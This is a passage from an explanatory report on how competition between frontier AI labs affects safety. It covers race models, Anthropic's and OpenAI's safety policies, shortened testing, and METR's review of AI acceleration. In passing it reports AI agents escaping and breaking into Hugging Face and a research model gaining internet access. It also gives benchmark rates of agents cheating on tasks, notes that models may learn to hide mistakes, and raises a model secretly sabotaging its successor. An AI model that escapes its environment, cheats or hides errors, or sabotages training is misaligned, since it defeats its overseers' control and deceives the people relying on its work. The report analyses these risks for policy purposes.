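Gan's formula shows how money and rivalry interact. The hazard reduction that a racing lab demands for a month's delay is

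*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of everything they have at stake. With *r* at 0.25% and κ at 7.5%, as before, three labs would behave as follows:

| Prize's share of the stakes | Hazard reduction a lab demands per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
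| 50% | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 75% | 12.0% | 95%, the most the model allows | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's model has no investors or debts, so the following link between investor pressure and the prize's share is an illustration, not one of Gan's results. In the main scenario, three businesses are worth 1 each and the prize is worth 3, so the prize is half of the total stakes of 6.

Now suppose each lab owes its suppliers two-thirds of a unit whether it wins or loses. The owners of a losing lab keep only one-third, while the prize is still worth 3. The total stakes fall to 4, the prize's share rises to 75%, and the labs demand 12.0% instead of 8.25%. If patient owners with no debts valued the lead at 1 instead of 3, the prize's share would be 25% and the labs would demand 4.5%.

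Adding a fourth lab alone raises the demand by 2.4 percentage points, and adding the debts alone raises it by 3.75. Adding both raises it by 8.3 points, to about 16.6%, which is more than the sum of the separate increases. The formula multiplies the prize's share by the number of rivals, so owners who care more about winning react more strongly to each new competitor.

This makes the damage hard to undo. With four indebted labs, paying off the debts would still leave a demand of 10.6%, and closing one lab would leave 12.0%. In Gan's main scenario, either figure is high enough for labs to put 95% of their computing power into capability research, so solving only one of the two problems would not slow them.

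### Joining the race to make it safer

Some people who fear the race between labs start new ones anyway, even though this may intensify it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a careful company could succeed, so that others would compete with it on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it should leave the world at less risk than if Anthropic didn't exist.

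The strategy is supposed to work in three ways. Commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over laws. Other labs can adopt the safety methods it publishes, such as its research on what happens inside a model. They may also copy its policies to attract staff and customers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy with their own within a few months.

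Anthropic has used its political influence at some risk to itself. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the White House supported, and then endorsed a major AI bill in California. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Amodei also points to strict filters against biological weapons, a delayed release of the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

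Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. The delay was costly, which supports Amodei's claim of sincerity, but OpenAI then started a race anyway with ChatGPT.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the AI safety movement that helped create Anthropic have turned against it. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The signers declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They objected that it warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened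 its pledges. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

One signer was Oliver Hart, co-author of the theory of amoral drift. Others included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree on anything about AI.

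Such a broad group could sign because the accusation, that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", fits opposing complaints. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while an opponent of regulation could sign because Anthropic wanted any bills at all. Some signers also run other AI companies. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people distrust Anthropic, but weak evidence for any particular charge.

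The charge about weaker pledges is well supported, since Anthropic did drop its promise to pause alone. The evidence on the lobbying charge is more mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. But the company also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz thought that bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

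Other critics object to the strategy itself. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Semafor, says that Anthropic's participation "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether it's ever right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

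### What would settle the dispute?

Comparing Anthropic with its competitors can't show whether it should have joined them. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety rankings, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). Tegmark chairs that institute and still signed the statement. The ranking and his signature are consistent, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be dangerous.

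Whether Anthropic makes AI development safer depends on how safe the whole industry would be without it. In Gan's model, two racing labs have a 53% chance of catastrophe and three have a 75% chance. By those figures, if Anthropic is the third lab, its good influence would have to reduce the cumulative hazard from all three by about 45% to cancel out the effect of its own entry. The break-even point in the model would be higher still, because racing labs go faster when the danger falls.

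That calculation assumes that nobody else would have taken Anthropic's place and that its founders would not have sped up OpenAI by staying. It also depends on how the dangers from different labs combine. In Polborn's model, a careful newcomer adds no danger, so even a small good influence would make its entry worthwhile.

The labs' internal records would be better evidence. If they showed that OpenAI or Google adopted a safeguard because job candidates or customers kept mentioning Anthropic, that would support Amodei. If they showed that rivals moved up training runs or raised budgets in response to new Claude models, that would support the critics. The timing of a safeguard alone is weaker evidence, because a government request or a public scare could have led several labs to act at once.

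The public evidence on how practices spread between labs is mixed. OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment thanks to broader testing and more work with outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). This is what we would expect in a race to the top, where labs compete to be safer. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses, so labs can also follow each other in loosening their rules.

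Another test is what Anthropic does with any lead it gains. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes the company plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. In Gan's main scenario, one lab's extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 74%. A month at the most dangerous moment might help more, but the plan still requires a lead long enough for the safety research.

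### Would it be enough if everyone in a lab wanted safety?

Three labs whose investors, executives and staff all cared only about humanity's future could still race if each lab believed that only its own victory would turn out well. Coming second would then be worth almost nothing to them, so the prize would make up nearly everything they had at stake. With π at 100%, Gan's formula gives a demand of 15.75%, higher than for the three indebted companies, so these altruists would be in more of a hurry than ordinary shareholders.

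Agreement inside each lab would slow the labs down only if they also trusted one another or could hold each other to a slower pace. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said in July that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios). Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September also depend on the whole industry.

A lab with no competitors couldn't lose the prize to a rival, so it would demand only 0.25%. Under Gan's assumptions, it would go as slowly as labs under a common rule, but it would still ignore harm to the public. The model also assumes that the lab judges the danger correctly. Amodei's complaint that OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously dates from before ChatGPT set off the commercial race, so if he is right, a lab can be careless even without a close rival.

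Competing labs under a common rule would also demand only 0.25%, no matter how much they owed their suppliers. The labs' owners and executives would still influence whether governments adopted such a rule and how faithfully the labs followed it.

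## Has competition made AI development less safe in practice?

The race models predict that labs will cut safety when a rival is close, but they can't show that any real lab has done so. That would take evidence that a lab weakened or skipped a safeguard, that it did so because of what a rival had done or might do, and that nothing else explains the decision better. The lab's reason is usually the hardest of these to establish, because labs seldom publish it. A lab's own admission is stronger evidence than what insiders told a journalist, and either is stronger than what outsiders have guessed from the timing.

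Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to competition. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and had not noticed it earlier, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody has attributed the gap to competition, and a simple mistake is enough to explain it. Hurried staff may make more mistakes like this, but only Anthropic's internal records could show that hurry caused this one.

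### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required specific protections for models with certain dangerous capabilities. If the company could not keep up with those protections, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

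The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic broadened over time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

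In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The right-hand column below follows the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Before February 2026 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | It promised not to train or release the model | It publishes its view of the risk and explains why it is going ahead; it may still choose to pause |
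| Rivals have weaker safeguards | It could lower its own | It need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends to the industry |
| Models become valuable enough for hostile states to steal | It promised a higher security standard | It recommends that standard to the whole industry |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Its general promise applied | It delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
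| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Its general promise applied | It matches or exceeds them, and delays if it has to |

Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from looser requirements and will tighten them if its rivals are strict or it is well ahead. As Williams and Freund emphasize, it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

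The starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. It has promised to match their safeguards only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. Suppose it has three such competitors and is 90% sure that each one is careful. If those judgments are independent, it can be only 73% sure that all three are. Under the old rule, the strict requirements would have stayed in force despite this uncertainty.

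Anthropic gives competition as the reason in the policy itself. It describes "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for something rivals might do.

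Anthropic (2026) emphasized other reasons when it announced the change. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that politicians had turned toward growth and competitiveness, and that no company could meet some of the requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Competition is not the whole explanation, because a lab without rivals couldn't meet that standard either, but such a lab could wait until someone worked out how to meet it.

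The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications for the change. The timing suggests the problem was real. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it dropped the threshold based on that ability.

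Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025. In the same month that it first put its security standard into effect, it stopped requiring the standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the danger from its models did not yet warrant such protection, and it did not mention any rival. The change is consistent with a company loosening its rules whenever they become burdensome, but also with one learning which rules are workable only when it has to apply them.

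Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). One critic replied under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another was astonished that people had written so much about the decision without mentioning how rich Anthropic's leaders would become when it sold shares. If money was the motive, owners' interests did more harm than competition. But the two are hard to separate, because the value of a lab's shares depends on keeping up with its rivals.

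The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". That judgment is fair, because Anthropic weakened a promise and admitted that fear of less careful rivals was one of its reasons, alongside politics and the limits of its tests. The evidence that competition contributed is stronger for this policy change than for any other.

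Until November 2026, the change affected only what Anthropic might do later. In a filing on November 2, the company warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had, judging by the models it expected to build. The old policy required Anthropic, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A lab that expects AI to double its rate of progress has very probably passed that point, or soon will. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make such a case. It promises to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, test Claude's behavior systematically, and write risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

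### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI changed its safety rules to allow for what competitors do. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower. The new version required safeguards matched to a model's capabilities, but let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

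To use the exception, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has changed the level of risk, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then drop to just above 3, and so could any other lab with the same clause, even if they would all prefer to stay at 8. The least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone, which is what Anthropic says it fears. The condition about overall danger is the main protection against this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

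OpenAI's rule allows it to weaken a safeguard and explicitly ties that permission to rivals. The clause is evidence of how OpenAI expected competition to affect it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard.

### Less time for tests

The best-known reports of hurried testing also concern OpenAI. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch that May, because executives wanted to show the model before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before the conference began. In August it published its safety document for the model, in which it rated the risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release.

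This case comes closer than any other to meeting the whole test. OpenAI shortened a safeguard, and unnamed insiders gave a rival's event as the reason. OpenAI itself did not give that reason, however, and nine days of testing doesn't prove that the model was dangerous.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that some testers were getting days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Her sources blamed the pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which could be true, but shorter tests might still miss problems. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Testers would not find a problem like that in a week unless the automated tests were much better than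 people at finding it.

OpenAI did most of GPT-4's testing before ChatGPT set off the commercial race, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how the same company behaved with less competition. It is only a rough idea because OpenAI grew from a research group into a large business in the meantime, and because a new model that closely resembles the last one may need less study.

Late safety documents are weaker evidence that competition has made AI development less safe. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. A model card summarizes how a model works and what tests found. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. A lab rushing to release a model might well delay the card, but so might a lab that doesn't think the card matters. A card can also be late even if the tests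 were done on time. These cases show poor disclosure, but without evidence of why the cards were late, they don't show whether competition was the cause.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its own speed

If AI speeds up AI research, outsiders have less time to notice a danger and respond. Anthropic therefore treats a doubling of its rate of progress as a threshold for special precautions if AI is plausibly a major cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, it wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

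Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

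The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess but still gave readers the wrong impression, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.4. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

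METR had given Anthropic a related warning in the spring. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR published its own estimate on November 5. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but called that figure a subjective estimate.

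Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers have to work far more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required speedup in methods has to be squared, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times. Evaluators and regulators don't have Anthropic's unreleased models to speed up their own work, so a delay of two or three months in disclosure sets them back further than it used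 to.

Nobody has shown that competition caused the understatement. Anthropic was uncertain, and its central estimate fell on the side it reported. It also had reasons of its own to avoid declaring the threshold crossed. Under its policy, doing so would require outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Concern about rivals may also have been a motive, but outsiders can only infer it.

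METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

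An earlier review makes this explanation more convincing. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might misbehave when the stakes are high. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but it removed nothing and asked only for minor changes of wording. A few weeks later, when METR examined how fast Anthropic's AI development was progressing, the company withheld a lot from it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the October review was light and drew only on the internal risk report, while the November team saw a great deal of raw data. But the pattern is what we would expect if Anthropic worried more about helping its rivals than about embarrassing itself.

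Secrecy of this kind weakens a safeguard, because outsiders have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it. But it may also protect safety, because publishing the redacted details could speed up the whole race if they would help other labs go faster. In Gan's model, sharing slows labs down only when every lab shares everything. If only one lab publishes its methods, it helps its rivals.

Anthropic also disclosed far more than it had to, which a lab that thought only about its competitive position would not have done. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented. The access included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, though METR did not test those models itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also credits the company with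 voluntarily revealing alarming facts in August.

### Pauses, and models the labs held back

Competition does not always keep a leading lab from pausing its work, since OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) links the decision to the agents that had escaped and broken into Hugging Face.

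According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These costs were real but small, and OpenAI accepted them while Anthropic remained free to continue. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that arrives a month late loses about 2.75% of what it expects to earn, so it would lose about 1% by arriving eleven days late. The pauses show that a leading lab will accept a loss of that size after a serious incident. We don't yet know whether it would stop for six months, or before anything had gone wrong.

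OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that gets out of its test environment can damage the lab's own systems, expose its secrets and lead to a police investigation. A pause over a danger that threatened only outsiders would be stronger evidence of its concern for others.

Labs have also kept finished models from the public. OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability, and Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2 (The Next Web). Labs lose sales by holding back a model, so these cases are evidence against the idea that labs release whatever they can. They are weaker evidence against the idea that labs race to develop AI, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A lab may also shelve a model because it is too expensive to run or because a better one is nearly ready.

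### Why do labs under the same pressure differ?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results from 25 scenarios testing whether AI agents cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
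| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four companies compete for the same customers, yet Grok cheated about 60 times as often as Astra. Pressure that falls equally on everyone can't explain that gap. Even within Google, where the owners and rivals are the same, one model cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Much of the variation must come from how a lab built and trained a particular model, so one model's score is a poor measure of how careful the company is.

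Competition may not put equal pressure on every lab. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team behind takes fewer safety precautions than the leader, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 ratings fit that prediction fairly well, since Anthropic, one of the leaders, ranked first and the companies that got an F were further behind. But the leading labs might also have rated better because they had more money for safety staff or founders who cared more about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety before there was much of a commercial race, so at least some of the difference between companies already existed.

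Comparisons between labs can show why one lab is safer than another, but not whether competition has made all of them less safe than they would otherwise be. If competition made every lab less cautious by the same amount, the differences between them would stay the same.

Some older ratings suggest that AI companies were all poorly prepared for a danger that outsiders would mostly bear. Grey and Segerie reproduce the institute's grades from the summer of 2025 for "existential safety", meaning how well each company had prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The highest grade was Anthropic's D. Google DeepMind got a D−, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek all got an F.

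The theory of externalities predicts this with or without a race, and we would also see it if nobody knew how to make such systems safe. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Curi and colleagues). A lab with no competitors would also lack that plan, but it would have more time to look for one.

### Does the market reward safety?

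Competition can reduce many ordinary AI failures, because customers want products that work and a lab that sells unreliable ones can lose business or end up in court. A company that uses an AI agent to reconcile its accounts, for example, will not want one that makes up the numbers. Among the four companies' flagship models in Gray Swan's tests, the ones that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that compete hardest for business customers.

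The market can reward only what buyers notice and care about, and the worst dangers fail on both counts.

| Failure | Can the buyer see it? | Who bears most of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fakes a result | Often, by checking its work | The buyer |
| A lab leaks a customer's data | Usually, but only afterwards | The buyer and the people in the data |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | No | The public |
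| A thief steals the model itself | Rarely | The lab and the thief's later victims |
| An unreleased model secretly sabotages the training of its successor | No | Possibly everyone |

Suppose a business gives an AI agent 100,000 tasks a year and spends $50 fixing the result each time the agent cheats. A model that cheats on 4% of tasks instead of 8% saves the business $200,000 a year, and it would pay most of that for the better model. Suppose a different safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. That safeguard is worth $10 million a year to the world, but only $1,000 to the business if it would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage. The business would therefore pay about 200 times less for the safeguard than for the more reliable model, even though the safeguard does 50 times as much good.

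Ten thousand such customers could together pay the safeguard's full value. But each gets the same protection whether or not it pays, so each would rather let the others pay. A lab that spends money on the safeguard anyway has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit.

Some safeguards put buyers off. A chemist whose legitimate question triggers a weapons filter gets a worse product and might switch to a lab with a looser filter. Customers also had no way to see that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, and the company took months to notice.

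Customers who check an agent's work poorly can also reward cheating, because cheating that passes inspection looks to them like a job done quickly and cheaply. A lab that trains its models to satisfy such customers may end up with models that are better at hiding their mistakes. More careful inspection helps, but it takes up time that the customer usually wanted the agent to save.

Fear of lawsuits fills part of the gap, but only up to the amount a lab can afford to pay, and victims have to prove what caused the harm. For the failures at the bottom of the table, that proof would depend mostly on records that only the lab has.

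Independent tests can help by revealing hidden differences between models. Once Gray Swan publishes the models' cheating rates, a buyer can choose Astra over Grok without first running 25 scenarios, and xAI has a commercial reason to improve. Publishing evidence about the speed of AI research inside a lab would help less. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on that subject, and a customer who read all of it might conclude that the fastest lab would soon have the best product.

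## Why is it hard for labs to agree to slow down, and what have they tried?

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued in a 2019 paper that five conditions make it easier for competitors to cooperate: they trust each other to keep their side of the agreement, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, they all lose a lot if nobody is, a company that is careful alone loses little, and a company that cheats gains little.

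The last four conditions correspond to the payoffs in the two-lab games described earlier. Let *a* be what a lab gets if both labs are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone goes fast, and *d* if both go fast. With a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, a lab does better by being careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the earlier stag hunt, where *a* to *d* were 4, 0, 3 and 2, a lab had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would cooperate. Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces that threshold to one half. Labs that don't trust each other can therefore reach an agreement if someone changes the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change, because a lab does better by defecting even when it is certain that its rival will cooperate.

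### The five conditions today

The labs have little trust in each other. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted its leaders, and Musk took OpenAI to court. The labs' record on promises also weakens trust. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did. OpenAI and Anthropic are now each other's closest rivals, and Anthropic has dropped its own promise to pause even if other labs didn't.

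Distrust also tends to grow, because when a lab visibly stops trusting a rival, the rival has reason to distrust it in return. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness. If labs retaliate at the first suspicious release, a misunderstanding can end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

The losses that labs would share are a more promising basis for an agreement, since the heads of the main labs say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. But they disagree about how likely that is. A lab that sees little danger has more to gain by cheating, and a more cautious lab that knows this will expect it to cheat.

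A lab that slows down alone would still owe its suppliers the same amount, while its customers and staff could move to a competitor. Labs also have a lot to gain from cheating on an agreement to slow down, because a small advantage matters more when the leading labs are close together.

But labs may overestimate the value of being first. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's work and know more about what customers want. Anthropic let ChatGPT start the commercial race, yet four years later investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. One example is weak evidence, however, and a lab that expects AI to start improving itself may think the next lead will be permanent.

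Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't usually cut safety to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. Drug companies can compete hard without trusting each other because outsiders enforce a minimum standard.

### Checking what a rival is doing

Labs can rely on an agreement to slow down only as far as they can detect cheating. A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or build a stronger model, so others can't tell from its chip count how fast it is advancing its AI.

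To enforce a slowdown, inspectors might have to detect very small violations. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the common rule that is best for three labs has each spend 0.06% of its computing power on capability research. If one lab secretly spent 0.33%, it would finish about 14 months early, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 59%. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice that the lab had diverted about one chip in 370.

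A milder rule is easier to enforce. If the rule may add at most 12 months, each lab spends 7.7% on capability research. A lab that secretly raised that share to 10% would divert more than eight times as much computing power as the first cheat. But it would gain less than two months and raise its chance of winning only to about 36%.

Employees can reveal cheating that inspectors miss. Thousands of people work at each of the biggest labs, and more than a thousand lab employees signed the July letter about pacing, so a lab would struggle to keep a large project secret. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about such a project.

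Labs would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is vague, competitors may have no clear line to enforce. A lab could keep a promise to "slow down" by training fewer models, training them later, or using them less in its own research. Each would still allow a different kind of progress.

### Competition law

US law generally bans competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit output, whatever their motive. Judges assess many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If labs agreed to delay better models, a court might treat the agreement as a safety standard or as a deal to withhold a product from customers.

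Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the development of industry standards. This gives labs some room to set safety standards together, but it doesn't settle whether they could legally agree on how fast to develop AI. Gan thinks the law can distinguish a limit on research from an agreement about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to determine whether customers would be better or worse off.

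There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because the leading labs could use a safety standard to keep out a new competitor, or together delay an expensive new model that none of them wanted to pay for. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. That argument works for a shared minimum of testing, but a limit on speed is harder to defend with it because speed is much of what the labs compete on.

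A law that sets the limit would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. Labs therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to ask the government to slow them all down.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

A US law would not bind Chinese labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Curi and colleagues). Amodei partly agrees, writing in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian governments (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

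The size of the lead therefore matters, and estimates of it vary with what is measured. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer.

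The gap in computing power looks much wider. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites is only a rough guide to two countries, but it suggests that China would struggle to pull far ahead quickly.

In Gan's model, a three-month lead would not improve safety much. If all the labs took three months longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to just under 70%. A twelve-month delay would lower it to 47%. The model doesn't include foreign labs, so these figures leave out any danger from China.

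The American lead might also last longer than the time it takes a Chinese lab to match today's best American model. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that one US official considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If American labs released stronger models more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The US government has also begun to require licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Amodei wants to keep export controls like these while the labs slow down.

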